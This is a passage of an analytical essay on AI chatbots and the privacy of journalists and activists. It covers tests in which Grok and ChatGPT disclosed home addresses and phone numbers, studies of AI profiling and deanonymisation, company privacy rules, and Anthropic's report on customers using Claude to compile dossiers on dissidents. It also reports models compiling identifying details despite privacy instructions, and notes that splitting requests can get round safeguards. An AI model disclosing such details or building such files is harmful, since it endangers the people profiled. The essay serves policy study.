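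Meta's Oversight Board had objected to reposting published addresses because a post can bring them to a large and angry audience. That objection fits Grok's reply about Portnoy but not the Futurism test, in which only the person asking saw each answer. A private answer is dangerous for a different reason. It goes straight to somebody who wants to find the person, and that person will probably never learn of it. Portnoy could at least see the reply on X and ask the company to remove it.

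### Data brokers, public records and the wrong door

Some of Grok's addresses came from data brokers. In *Dear Chatbots*, an analysis for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, Sherman (2026) points out that Futurism's screenshots show a broker listed as a source for at least part of the information. These brokers are "people search" companies, which copy public records, link them to named people and sell the results online, often for a few dollars or less. They rarely check who is buying. Sherman writes that abusers have used them for decades to find and attack people, mostly women, and that people planning political violence now use them too.

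A chatbot with web search can look up a broker's listing when somebody asks, even if the address was not in its training data. Some newer address laws let people demand that brokers delete their listings, which should also make the addresses harder for a chatbot to find. Other copies may remain in public records, on old personal websites or in forgotten documents.

Brokers had already removed much of the practical obscurity of paper records. As Sherman notes, a broker's customer can be anywhere in the country and needs only a name and perhaps an approximate age. Brokers charge so little that a chatbot doesn't save the searcher much money. It helps more by saving time, because brokers' databases are crowded and confusing to sort through. According to Harrison Dupré, Grok was remarkably efficient at checking these databases against social media profiles, workplace websites and school records.

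Grok also matched people wrongly. Counting former addresses and the dozen answers about other people, it gave the wrong home almost twice as often as the right one. Someone living in one of those homes may share only a similar name with the intended target. Germaneness and public-figure status are irrelevant to a person with no part in any controversy, who would have no idea why an angry stranger was at the door. Grok sometimes asked for more details to narrow a search, which at least signalled that it was unsure, but only after it had listed everyone's addresses.

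Sherman also tested Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI, and all four declined to provide a home address. This is weak evidence that they would withhold a particular person's address, because he asked for "someone's" address without giving a name. In response to follow-up questions, Gemini named several people-search services, and ChatGPT described the kinds of places where addresses appear and then, when he asked, listed ten brokers. Both warned him against harassment. Sherman concedes that an ordinary search engine would lead people to the same brokers, but he wants chatbot companies to stop making them easier to find. He is less hopeful that the companies will stop lobbying for the right to scrape public records, because their businesses depend on scraping.

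The main objection to refusing to give out home addresses is that many people have good reasons to want one. Someone may need to deliver court papers, and a journalist like Charles Kratovil may need to check where an official lives. A chatbot usually can't verify such reasons. Refusing harms these people fairly little, since they can still consult the records themselves. A determined stalker can too, so refusals probably do more to stop people who act on impulse than people who plan.

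### How much a model can find from a name

In *Profiling for Pennies* (2026), Chen, Zhang and colleagues measured how much an AI system can compile about a person beyond an address. Their subjects were thirty computer scientists who had agreed to take part. The researchers gave the system only each person's name and institution, and people then checked every fact it found.

With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the system found about 96 facts per person in about 21 minutes, and 93 per cent of them were correct. Human experts took slightly less time and found about 15 facts, all correct. A version using GPT-4o found about 70 facts in five minutes but refused to profile nearly a third of the people. The speed in Chen and colleagues' summary, over 90 per cent accuracy within ten minutes for under $3, applies to this GPT-4o version. A version using GPT-4.1 found the most facts, about 101, but roughly one in five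 was wrong.

The researchers chose people with many reliable public records, so most people would probably be harder to profile. The water reporter, who has six years of articles and conference appearances online, is closer to these scientists than to the average person. At an error rate of 7 per cent, a file of 96 entries would contain six or seven false ones, and a reader could not easily tell which.

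The results depended mostly on web search. Without it, none of five ordinary chatbot models got more than 7 per cent of its facts right, so they had evidently not memorized much about these people. Three of the five refused at least 70 per cent of the requests. Those three stopped refusing once the researchers turned on search, although Gemini's separate "deep research" mode refused every time. The models tested are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often or find more.

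Chen and colleagues also asked 60 people how invasive they found different kinds of profiling. Participants rated conclusions that combined several sources as more invasive than facts from a single source. But their answers about how much investigating public information invades privacy ranged from not at all to severely. Many people seem to object to the combined profile without being sure that collecting the information was wrong.

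### How well a model can name an anonymous author

Identification works in the opposite direction, from a text to the person behind it. This matters to activists who post anonymously and to sources whom reporters quote without naming. Several researchers have tested it on 1,250 interviews in which professionals described how they used AI. Anthropic published the interviews in December 2025 after removing some identifying details.

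*Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) used widely available tools to link six of 24 scientists' interviews to specific published works, which was sometimes enough to identify the interviewee. Lermen and colleagues thought they had identified nine of 33, though nobody could confirm every match. Both studies selected interviews in which scientists discussed particular research. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) searched all 1,250 interviews and verified 43 matches, or 3.4 per cent. So the risk was high for people who described work they had published under their own names, and much lower for everyone else.

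Because Anthropic had not released the real names, Wen and Li wrote 822 artificial interviews based on public information about real people. They tested fifteen model set-ups, and the best five named the right person in 47 or 48 per cent of interviews. Six set-ups were right 89 to 97 per cent of the time when they expressed high confidence. A user could therefore ignore the less confident guesses and rely on the rest, although some would still be wrong.

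In a further test, telling the models to protect privacy reduced accuracy from 75 to 22 per cent. But in 37 per cent of the answers that withheld a name, the model had found it during its search, and 58 per cent of them still gave details that distinguished the person. A refusal can stop a chatbot from disclosing a name without stopping it from compiling the information. This matters less if nobody sees or keeps the search results, but a company that runs its own AI system may keep them.

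The most capable models can sometimes name an author without searching. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave models a single text, with no web access and no list of candidates. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the author of 55 per cent of about 15,000 anonymous reviews written for a 2020 machine-learning conference. The conference had never made the reviews or their authors public, so the model could not simply have memorised the answers. The model also gave the right username for 69 per cent of comments by Reddit users who had posted more than 500 times in the past year. When it stated a confidence of at least 25 per cent, it was right 87 per cent of the time.

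Accuracy depended heavily on how much of a person's writing the model had probably seen in training. Another Anthropic model, Opus 5.5, identified 92 per cent of stories by authors it rated as very familiar and none of 91 stories by unknown ones. Lermen and colleagues concluded that practical obscurity no longer protects people who post under pseudonyms. That conclusion seems too strong for people who have published little, at least when a text contains no revealing facts.

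Here a public role directly increases the danger. If the water reporter wrote an unsigned complaint about her own newspaper, her style might identify her. The teacher's style probably wouldn't identify him, since he has published little, but an agent with web search still might if he mentioned teaching chemistry and living near an incinerator. The reporter has few ways to protect herself. Desai and colleagues found that models rarely refuse to guess, and that having an AI rewrite a text helps only partly. Deleting old articles doesn't remove them from models already trained on them.

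### Grok and its rivals since December 2025

In February 2026 Grok reportedly gave out the legal name and birthdate of Siri Dahl, an adult performer who had tried to keep them private. Her audience knew her work without needing either detail. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1443* records that nobody had asked for this information, and that accounts impersonating her under her legal name reportedly appeared afterwards. Strangers often need a legal name to locate someone who works under a stage name, though the name itself does not give a location.

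Matt Novak, a journalist at the technology site Gizmodo, got a different result when he asked five chatbots for his own phone number in May. In *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number*, Novak (2026) writes that Grok refused even when he claimed it was a matter of life and death. ChatGPT gave him a number he had used for many years, and then his former address. Both apparently came from a request for government records he had sent to a federal agency in 2016. When he asked for another number, ChatGPT gave him one belonging to a different Matt Novak. He also mentions a software developer in Israel who began receiving customer-service calls because Gemini was giving out his number.

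The three sets of tests asked for different things:

| | Harrison Dupré: addresses of private people | Sherman: an address, with no name given | Novak: his own telephone number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | Gave 10 current home addresses for 33 names | Not tested | Refused |
| ChatGPT | Declined | Declined, then listed data brokers | Gave an old number, then an old address |
| Gemini | Declined | Declined, then named people-search services | Refused, and offered his email addresses |
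| Claude | Declined | Declined | Refused |

Grok may have become stricter between December and May, but Novak asked it for one telephone number, not a home address, and he is a journalist whose name it may have recognised. A fair comparison would put the same requests to each chatbot, cover more names, and be repeated as the companies release new versions. Nobody appears to have published one. The OECD's *Grok AI Chatbot Exposes Sensitive Personal Data of Individuals* is an automated summary of news coverage, so it does not independently confirm Futurism's results. ChatGPT's answers to Novak show that a chatbot that declined in one test can disclose contact details in another, whatever its maker's written rules say.

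Gemini perhaps gave the most suitable answer for a working journalist. It withheld Novak's telephone number and suggested two email addresses that he had chosen to publish, so someone with a tip or a complaint could still reach him. Perplexity, the fifth chatbot, hid his email address but readily gave out his username on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. Whether that was reasonable depends on whether he had published the username for sources.

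## Company rules on partly public people: Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic

US libel law has a category for people who are public only in connection with one controversy. Meta has a similar category for Facebook and Instagram, but uses it to decide which insults to remove, not which facts people may compile. OpenAI and Anthropic each address privacy in a published document on how their chatbots should behave, but neither company defines a partly public person.

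### Meta's protection for journalists and activists

Facebook's original bullying policy did not protect public figures, because the company wanted people to be free to criticise anyone in the news. In 2019 it began removing the most severe attacks on public figures. Two years later, shortly before the company renamed itself Meta, its head of safety promised in *Advancing Our Policies on Online Bullying and Harassment* (Davis, 2021) to remove severe sexualised attacks on any public figure, and to give extra protection to journalists and human rights defenders who become famous "involuntarily or because of their work".

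Facebook called these people "involuntary" public figures because, according to Cyprus Mail's *Facebook to change rules on attacking public figures on its platforms* (2021), they are in the public eye for their work rather than their public personas. The word fits the chemistry teacher badly, because he chose to testify against the incinerator. In *Gertz*, Justice Powell treated that kind of choice as the main reason for giving public figures less protection. But Davis was making a different point, that fame increases the risk of bullying, especially for women and minorities. People don't choose that abuse just because they choose a public role.

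Meta has since renamed the category "limited scope public figures". Its *Bullying and Harassment* policy, as of late November 2026, applies the term to people known mainly for activism or journalism and to those who became famous involuntarily. Meta published this definition because its Oversight Board had recommended doing so in a case about protests in Russia supporting the opposition politician Alexei Navalny.

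These people get more protection than politicians and celebrities, but less than private adults:

| What a post does | Politician or celebrity | Journalist or activist | Private adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatens to release a home address | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| Makes claims about the person's sexual activity | Stays up | Removed | Removed |
| Ranks the person by looks or character | Stays up | Removed | Removed |
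| Calls the person incompetent or dishonest | Stays up | Stays up | Removed if the person reports it |
| Makes claims about a romantic relationship or sexual orientation | Stays up | Stays up | Removed if the person reports it |

Much of this makes sense, because readers need to be able to call a reporter dishonest but don't need to rank her looks to judge her articles. The last row is harder to justify. Under this policy, Meta would remove a post about Khadija Ismayilova's sex life but not one about who her boyfriend was, although neither was related to her reporting on corruption. Some of the people Meta consulted wanted it to remove every attack unrelated to a public figure's line of work, a rule close to the germaneness test in libel law. Others wanted it to allow all attacks. Meta chose to remove only a list of specific attacks.

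The Oversight Board considered a post that mocked an activist for her injuries from a violent attack. The post made up a story about a badly worded letter and suggested that she had brought the injuries on herself. Meta classed her as a limited scope public figure and told the Board that the post broke its rules, so her activism did not remove her protection from mockery over an assault.

The category's limits are less clear. Meta's ordinary public figures include anyone with more than a million followers or "substantial news coverage", which would describe many television journalists. The policy doesn't specify which definition applies to someone who meets both, though the phrase "primary fame" suggests that a famous journalist still counts as a journalist. Meta also removes coordinated harassment of people at high risk of offline harm, even when each post would be acceptable alone. Its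 list of such people includes human rights defenders but not journalists, who are covered only if they qualify under another heading.

Under Meta's rules, as in defamation law, a person's public status affects what others may say about them. But Meta's rule against threatening to release someone's address protects public figures and private individuals equally.

### OpenAI's privacy rule

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In the version of 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) tells its models to decline requests for someone's private or sensitive details, "even if the information is available somewhere online". Under this rule, being public does not by itself make such information fair to repeat. The rule has the Spec's highest level of authority, so neither users nor businesses that build products on the model can switch it off. *Sharing the latest Model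 Spec*, OpenAI's announcement of an earlier version, gives detailed instructions for building a bomb and for violating someone's privacy as examples of what a model should never provide.

OpenAI illustrates its rules with several examples instead of listing the facts it considers private. It says that what counts as private depends partly on context, and that models should be able to give out information about public figures that is generally public and unlikely to cause harm.

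In an example from OpenAI's Model Spec, a user in Toronto asks for the mayor's telephone number and email address. The model should give the contact details of the mayor's office, and refusing on privacy grounds would violate the Spec. If the user then asks for the mayor's personal mobile number, the model should refuse and offer to help the user reach her through official channels. Since even an elected official's personal mobile number is private, a reporter's certainly is too.

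In another example, a user wants a list of estate agents in a Texas city. The model should supply names and contact details, although most estate agents are private individuals. This example is more useful than the mayor's for the case of the water reporter, because it shows that professional contact details can be fair to provide whether or not the person is a public figure.

In a third example, a user asks for the email addresses, home addresses, phone numbers, social security numbers and credit card details of everyone at a company called Acme, supposedly to propose a business partnership. The model should withhold the private details, including any that have leaked, but help the user approach the company in some other way. It should not refuse outright, nor should it guess employees' email addresses from a formula and send messages to see which ones bounce.

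OpenAI makes one large exception by letting a model transform or analyse personal data that the user supplies, for example by turning an alumni directory into a spreadsheet of names and telephone numbers. OpenAI reasons that the user already has the information, so reformatting it adds little risk. This is true of a directory but less convincing if the incinerator's operator pastes in forty scraps of information about the teacher from data brokers, old newspapers and social media and asks for one tidy table. The operator already had every scrap, but a compilation can be more powerful than its parts, as the Supreme Court recognised in the rap-sheet case. The model has some grounds to decline, because the exception covers only "limited" requests and doesn't allow it to fill in missing details, but OpenAI also tells it to assume that users have the right to provide what they provide.

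OpenAI has updated the Spec twice since October 2025, in December 2025 and August 2026. Its *Model Release Notes* describe these updates as mainly about teenagers, false premises and the limits of what models can do, and mention no change to the privacy rule.

### Claude's constitution and Anthropic's usage policy

Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* in January 2026 and uses it in training. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write that they generally prefer cultivating good judgement to imposing rules, because rules can't anticipate every situation. They concede that judgement is less predictable and harder for outsiders to check. They also tell Claude that being unhelpful is never automatically safe, and that excessive caution is as real a risk as harm.

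Anthropic's constitution for Claude lists "privacy and freedom from undue surveillance" alongside other values, such as access to information and creative expression. It does not rank them, and it leaves Claude to weigh them when they conflict. The constitution also has a few absolute prohibitions, such as on helping to make biological weapons, but none of them concerns personal information.

Askell and colleagues distinguish the people whose instructions Claude should follow from third parties whose interests it should consider. When somebody asks Claude about a reporter, she is a third party, so Claude should consider her interests even though she isn't in the conversation to explain them.

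Anthropic asks Claude to weigh a possible harm by factors such as how likely and severe it is, how vulnerable the people involved are, and how much difference Claude's help would make. Help makes less difference if the information is freely available. This is sensible for most subjects, since refusing to explain something in every chemistry textbook protects nobody. It is risky for home addresses, because data brokers' listings are freely available too, and the Grok tests showed how much a chatbot can speed up a search of them. Claude would therefore have to consider how much work it was saving the person who asked, as well as whether the address was online.

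Claude can almost never verify who is writing. Under the constitution, it should also imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the reply that would be best as a policy for all of them. Suppose a thousand people ask for the reporter's work email address. Most have a tip, a complaint or a press release, and the few who want to abuse her could find the address under her articles anyway. If a thousand people ask where she lives, many may still be harmless, such as old friends or people delivering court papers. But the harmless ones can usually reach her at the newspaper, while a single violent one could kill her. Claude should therefore not give out her home address, and it can refuse without accusing the person who asked of anything.

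Imagining a thousand people sending the same request works less well when Claude has to guess who they are. Those asking about a nationally known columnist might be mostly readers and students, but those asking about the target of a harassment campaign might be mostly harassers, and Claude may not know that the campaign is happening.

Anthropic's usage policy, which is separate from its constitution, prohibits customers from using Claude to compile files on activists, journalists and dissidents. This is the rule in these documents most relevant to files on critics, because it covers compiling information rather than individual facts. Unlike the constitution, the policy lets Anthropic close a customer's account for a violation, even if Claude detected no problem in any individual request at the time.

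### Eight requests about one reporter

Suppose somebody asks a chatbot for eight things about the water reporter, who in this example has two children, and gives no reason. Anthropic's constitution leaves all eight requests to Claude's judgement, so the right-hand column shows what Claude would probably decide.

| Request | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution and usage policy |
|---|---|---|
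| Summarise her articles | Settled: yes | Yes |
| List her corrections | Nearly settled: yes, with citations | Yes |
| Trace her newspaper's funding | Settled for owners and large funders | Yes, with some doubt about small donors |
| Find her work email address | Settled: yes | Almost certainly yes |
| Find her home address | Settled: no | Very probably no |
| Name her children's school | Settled: no | Very probably no |
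| Find out when she goes to the gym | Judgement, probably no | Almost certainly no |
| Compile everything about her | Judgement, apart from the private details | Judgement, unless the ban on files applies |

The journalist published her articles under her own name for the public to read, so privacy is no reason for the model to refuse to compile them. The only limit in OpenAI's document comes from copyright. The model shouldn't help the user get around a newspaper's paywall, but it can summarise what is openly available.

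Listing a reporter's corrections could embarrass her, and OpenAI allows models to share public information about public figures only if disclosure is unlikely to cause harm. But "harm" shouldn't include the embarrassment of having made a mistake in print, or the rule would protect reporters from the scrutiny they apply to others. The greater danger is that the model gets the list wrong. OpenAI separately warns against spreading inaccurate and damaging information about people, and wants citations for personal data where possible. A link to each correction would let the user check it. A good answer would also mention roughly how many articles she has written, since six corrections in six hundred articles is a much better record than six in twenty.

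**Her newspaper's funding** is mostly information about a company. If a water contractor owns a share of the newspaper, readers have good reason to know. The request is harder to judge if the newspaper also takes donations, because a list of everyone who gave £10 would reveal the sympathies of many private people and explain little about the paper's finances. Neither company discusses this, but both documents contain enough about privacy for a model to name the large funders and leave out the small ones.

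OpenAI's examples of the mayor's office and the estate agents show that the model can share a journalist's work email address if her newspaper publishes it. If the newspaper doesn't, the model should suggest contacting the newsdesk rather than guess her address from the pattern of her colleagues' addresses. Under Anthropic's constitution, free availability and low risk both favour answering.

OpenAI's rule against compiling a journalist's or activist's home address has no exception for good reasons, so it applies to a process server as much as to a stalker. OpenAI also tries to keep such information out of its models by excluding known personal-data aggregators from its training data, according to *Privacy designed with intelligence* (2025). This doesn't stop a model from finding addresses by searching the web.

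Claude declined to give out addresses in the tests by Futurism and Sherman. The constitution gives it good reasons to decline but doesn't require it to. A user could argue that the address is in the land register, that he has legal papers to serve and that refusing only wastes his time. Each point relates to something Anthropic has told Claude to take seriously.

**Her children's school.** OpenAI's allowance for public figures doesn't cover this, because the children are not public figures even if their mother is. Anthropic's attention to vulnerability also weighs against compiling it. The school could occasionally matter to somebody checking her work. If she covered a dispute over closing a school, for example, readers might want to know whether her children went there, and the user could ask her or her editor that yes-or-no question. The water reporter covers contracts, so the question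 doesn't arise.

OpenAI's privacy rule doesn't mention routines or movements. If the reporter posts a photograph after the same spin class every Saturday, a model could describe her gym hours as generally public. It should still decline to share them, because a reliable time and place lets someone wait for her, but it would have to infer this from the rule's wording on harm and context. Imagining a thousand people making the request makes it easier to refuse than the one for her address. Some people have a proper reason to want an address, but it is difficult to think of anyone who needs to know when a stranger exercises.

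OpenAI's rule applies to types of information, and OpenAI doesn't explain when a combination of acceptable facts becomes unacceptable. By analogy with the Acme example, the model should produce a profile with a journalist's articles, corrections, employer and work email address, and leave out her home, children and gym. That profile would be reasonable, and a similar one would help anyone preparing to be interviewed by her. But it depends on the model sorting every fact correctly, including hundreds that are neither as clearly public as her articles nor as clearly private as her home address, such as where she went to university, whom she worked with ten years ago and what she posted about her divorce.

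Knowing what the file is for would help to answer those questions, but the model can't easily find out. In its section on illegal activity, OpenAI tells models never to ask about a user's intent in order to decide whether to refuse, with good reason, because anyone with bad intentions would lie and everyone else would feel accused. The rule presumably still allows the model to ask "What do you want to find out about her?", as a human researcher would before starting. Somebody preparing for an interview can answer that in a sentence, and the model can use the answer to decide what to leave out.

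It is hard to decide what counts as a file under Anthropic's usage policy. The ban clearly covers a security department's request for a reporter's contacts and habits. A podcast producer who wants two pages on a journalist appearing as a guest is also asking for separate facts to be gathered into one record, but it would be strange to treat her as a spy. The sensible reading is that the ban is about surveillance and intimidation, so the result again depends on a purpose that Claude usually has to infer. A government that wants the file is a clearer case. Anthropic asks Claude not to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, partly because such efforts used to need many people, any of whom could refuse. The shortage of analysts that limited the reports on campus protesters was a similar check, though an accidental one.

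Someone can also make the eight requests separately. A user who asks for her articles on Monday, her employer on Tuesday and the name of her gym in a new conversation on Wednesday may never make a request that looks like compiling. Under OpenAI's rule, a model that judges each message alone would still refuse to give the most dangerous facts, because the order of the requests doesn't matter. Anthropic's approach is easier to get around, because Claude needs context to judge well and a user can withhold it. But Anthropic can look for patterns across an account, which the model can't do within a single conversation.

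### Vague wording and unnecessary refusals

The main complaint about vagueness is that the reporter can't tell in advance how a chatbot will treat her. She might read both documents and still not know whether OpenAI considers her a public figure, because the company doesn't define the term and the only example in its privacy rule is a mayor. OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that AI needs a clear public framework and that more people should be able to understand it. A sentence on journalists and activists, like the one Meta has written, would serve that aim.

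Yuval Shany, a law professor, makes a related criticism of Anthropic in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*. He objects to the company's assumption that the public will not be interested in some of the details, and argues that if the constitution is hard for ordinary people to read, Anthropic should have written a version for them. In the constitution's preface, Askell and colleagues explain that Claude is the primary audience and that they chose precision over accessibility. That may be the right choice for training a model, but it doesn't help a reporter who wants to know what strangers can get Claude to find out about her.

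There is a good argument for not trying to list every permitted fact. Such a list would be out of date within months and wrong in unusual cases. Even the job of the reporter's husband, who sells pumps, would be hard to classify. Judges have not managed to write such a list in sixty years of defamation cases.

That defence is weaker for home addresses. Askell and colleagues say that firm rules make most sense when mistakes would do serious harm, when individual judgement may not be reliable enough, or when flexibility would encourage manipulation. Giving out a reporter's address seems to meet all three conditions. The harm can be fatal, Claude can't check who is asking, and anyone who wants the address can falsely claim to need it for serving court papers. So Anthropic's own reasoning supports a rule like OpenAI's for information that reveals where someone can be found, and judgement for other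 information.

Critics of over-refusal say that companies find it easier to refuse requests than to distinguish harmful ones from harmless ones, and that this harms people who have done nothing wrong. The profiling experiment by Chen and colleagues partly supports this, because several models refused to profile scientists who had public careers and had agreed to take part. The refusals were also inconsistent, since some of those models stopped refusing once they could search the web.

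Several people might want to know about the water reporter's record. A procurement official has documents showing that a contract was rigged. Before deciding whether to give them to her, he wants to know whether she has ever exposed a source, how her newspaper behaved when a company sued it, and whether a contractor owns part of it. If she is careless, he could lose his job. A small supplier who has agreed to an interview wants to see how she treated the last three people in his position. The chemistry teacher wants to know whether she has written fairly about incinerators. All of them need her published work, her corrections and perhaps an account of any complaints that a press regulator upheld, but they don't need her address.

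A chatbot that refuses such requests because they concern a named journalist gives her very little protection, and the refusal does more harm to people with few resources. The incinerator's operator can hire a public relations firm to research her, as Monsanto did with its critics, while the teacher may have only the chatbot. If it refuses and he tries one with weaker safeguards, he may get her address without asking for it, since Grok often gave Futurism's reporters more information than they had requested.

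Being easy to find is a poor reason to be relaxed about repeating someone's address, because the harm comes from one particular person having it. The objection that it is pointless to withhold what everyone can find is stronger for song lyrics, since one more copy hurts the songwriter very little. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a 2024 critique of the document's first version, makes a similar point about copyright. OpenAI gave song lyrics and a paywalled article as examples under one rule, but anyone can find the lyrics with a search engine in seconds, whereas the newspaper deliberately restricts access to the article.

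OpenAI and Anthropic both recognise that refusing can do harm. OpenAI marks several refusals as violations, including a refusal to give out the contact details of the mayor's office, and Anthropic warns Claude against a "refuse-if-in-doubt" attitude. But neither has published an example about a journalist or an activist. An example in which the model lists a reporter's corrections but declines to name her street would probably help both her and the people checking her work more than another paragraph of principle would.

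An example would still only describe what a company intends. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. In May 2026, for example, ChatGPT disclosed Matt Novak's old telephone number and address. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements from companies' published guidelines, using other AI models as judges, and found gaps in compliance of up to 20 per cent. Those models are now old, and a gap on a rule about tone matters less than one on a rule about addresses. But clear rules made the test possible. Researchers can check fairly easily whether a model gives out a home address that its maker has told it to withhold, but checking whether it has weighed a reporter's privacy properly is much harder because reasonable people would disagree about the right answer.

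## Files on journalists and dissidents built with Claude

Anthropic forbids its customers to compile files on journalists, activists and dissidents, but some customers have used Claude to do so anyway. Anthropic's threat report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (10 September 2026) describes these cases, which were among the operations the company shut down between December 2025 and August 2026. Nearly all the surveillance it covers was carried out by government-aligned organisations, which mostly watched exiles and minorities that those governments had long pursued.

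Claude mainly saved labour for the people who built these files. A Chinese unit that gathers intelligence on religious groups once employed many teams of analysts. According to Anthropic, it is now a single office that uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that in Mali, one consultant built a system that takes data from the country's mobile operators and produces dossiers on people. A shortage of analysts, which limited the US reports on campus protesters, would hardly slow operations like these.

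### Files for officials in the United Arab Emirates

One Claude user ran a covert campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement. Anthropic linked the campaign with high confidence to officials of the UAE government. The user built detailed personal files on prominent journalists and 18 members of the European Parliament. The user also compiled dossiers on UN special rapporteurs, independent experts who report to the UN on human rights, after they criticised the UAE's conduct in Sudan.

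Anthropic has not disclosed what the files said about anyone. Much of the source material was probably public, since parliamentary votes, newspaper articles and UN reports all are, and Anthropic mentions no hacking in this case. It describes some of the output as "individually profiled targeting lists". That suggests the user collected facts and also judged how the campaign might approach or attack each person, though Anthropic gives no example.

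The rest of the campaign suggests what the files were for. The user managed about 300 fake influencer accounts and set up a front organisation that copied the identity of a real Swiss one. The user also wrote testimony for two people to deliver to the UN Human Rights Council as if they were independent witnesses, and kept any mention of the UAE out of both speeches. In a campaign like this, a dossier on a rapporteur is material for discrediting her without revealing who is doing it. In standing instructions to Claude, the user named senior UAE officials as the intended readers of the work. Anthropic could not confirm that any of the dossiers reached them.

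Some of this research would have been unobjectionable if the UAE had done it openly. Members of the European Parliament hold public office, and lobbyists in Brussels routinely keep notes on how they vote. A government accused by a UN expert is also entitled to examine her methods and publish a rebuttal under its own name. The journalists are different because they hold no office and the files on them go to a government with a police force. The Intercept (2026) quotes the US State Department's 2024 assessment of the UAE, which cites credible reports of arbitrary detention and of repression of people in other countries. A reporter in Brussels may be safe from arrest while her sources in Dubai are at risk of it.

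### Journalists of the Uyghur diaspora

Another user worked in Chinese and shared the priorities of Chinese state security. Anthropic thinks, with low confidence, that this was a contractor and not the security service itself. The main targets were Uyghurs in Syria who had joined units of the new Syrian army that China designates as terrorist. The user looked for people close to those units who might inform on them, and also watched journalists in the Uyghur diaspora, especially those at the *Uyghur Post*.

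The user had collected messages in bulk from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. Claude turned them into records in Chinese, matched the same person's accounts on different platforms and mapped who knew whom. It is unclear how much of this was public. Anybody can read an open Telegram channel, but people who write in a WhatsApp group are normally writing to its members, and none of them had agreed to give information to a foreign government.

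The user drew on these messages to profile people who seemed short of money, separated from their families or losing faith in their cause. The user also picked out those with relatives still in Xinjiang, the Uyghurs' homeland in China. Anthropic points out that only somebody working with China's domestic security services could make use of such relatives. The profiles were for recruitment, and the user offered to pay some people for reports on the armed units.

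The user planned to organise mass complaints against the reporters on social media, portray them as fronts for foreign interests and spread the attacks with automated accounts. Anthropic describes these as plans and does not report that anyone carried them out. Any government would want intelligence on armed units it regards as terrorist, but that reason doesn't cover reporters, and the user's plans for them had nothing to do with violence.

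Anthropic also doesn't say that the user compiled information on the journalists' relatives or weaknesses, as the user did for the potential informants. But the same messages and method would have worked for the journalists too. If an exiled editor's mother still lives in Xinjiang, the Chinese police can reach the mother even though they can't reach the editor. The editor may have mentioned her mother's town in one post and her mother's poor health in another, and neither detail would have meant much to most readers.

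### A platform that sorted people by location and leaning

In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that was building a commercial surveillance platform, and connected it with S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean company that sells intelligence tools. The user gave Claude about 25 social media posts at a time, from people in Iran and the Persian Gulf region and from the diaspora. Claude was to assign each author a location, a political leaning and a demographic group (urban, clerical, military, youth, diaspora or rural), and to rate its confidence. The platform sorted members of the diaspora into supporters and opponents of the government.

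People had chosen to write the posts, but the platform inferred their leaning and group, and presumably many of their locations. It then produced briefings in formal Arabic, in the style of government documents, with suggested messages to counter the opinions it had found. Its customers were probably in the Gulf.

S2T's customers probably wanted to know who the individuals were, whereas a pollster classifying posts in much the same way to measure public opinion would need only the totals. In 2023 the journalism network Forbidden Stories described a company brochure that offered to use fake accounts to enter private groups, copy their membership lists and eventually break into members' devices. The user Anthropic banned had prepared more than 255 fake accounts. However, Anthropic caught the project at the pilot stage and found no evidence that anyone had used the later steps against real people.

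The confidence ratings may give a false impression of accuracy. Suppose a platform like this one classifies 10,000 people, of whom 500 oppose the government, and gets nine out of ten right in both groups. It will correctly label 450 opponents, but it will also label 950 of the other 9,500 as opponents. About two thirds of the people on the list would be there by mistake. A pollster could correct for that error, but someone the police question because of it could not, and would probably never learn that a few sarcastic posts had put her on the list.

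### Leverage as an entry in a file

An accurate inference can do more damage than the facts behind it. Suppose the incinerator's operator reads that the chemistry teacher's roof is leaking, that his daughter has moved back home and that he has sold his car. Each fact is trivial alone, but from all three the operator concludes that the teacher needs money and might drop the campaign in return for a settlement. He has never told anyone that, and the operator now knows to offer him one.

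Some users in Anthropic's report required such conclusions in every file. The Chinese religious affairs unit collected birth dates, immigration dates and social media accounts, and its template also had fields for each person's scandals and anything officials could use as leverage. Its subjects ranged from cardinals to private citizens, and included an instructor at a college affiliated with Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. In Iran, two security units added information to a shared system, where each person's file held a national identity number, beliefs, criminal record, social media accounts and a tab marked "action". An analyst whose form has a space for leverage will look for something to put there, even if the person has only worked as a teacher.

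Opponents of a government can create the same danger. Anthropic found a campaign whose operators included at least four employees of media outlets run by an Iranian exile opposition group. They profiled people inside Iran by city, age, occupation, political alignment and arrest history, and used nearly 52,000 messages to write psychological dossiers on dozens of them. The group was looking for recruits, but if the Iranian police obtained the files, they would have a list of likely dissidents with notes on how to persuade each one.

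### One summary for a reader and a security service

Other files contained little except journalism. A China-based user, probably a government contractor, had Claude summarise 15 to 30 or more foreign news articles a day, score them for political sensitivity and put them into briefings for officials. Some of the briefings recommended action that only a state could take.

The first step, summarising, is a service that millions of people use. A chatbot should summarise the water reporter's articles for the teacher, and a security officer could get the same summary by making the same request. Nothing in her articles is private, so no rule about types of information would separate the two requests. They differ only when somebody adds a sensitivity score or a recommended punishment, and an officer can add those himself later without the chatbot.

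The same is true of announced events. A Chinese state security bureau asked for the gathering point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver, and for the venues of Uyghur cultural events in Turkey. Organisers normally publish such details because they want people to come. Withholding them from chatbot answers would inconvenience marchers and hardly affect the bureau, which could find them in the organisers' announcements. The account's overall activity revealed more than any single question, because the bureau used it to produce daily briefings, in a government format, that labelled major human rights organisations as hostile forces.

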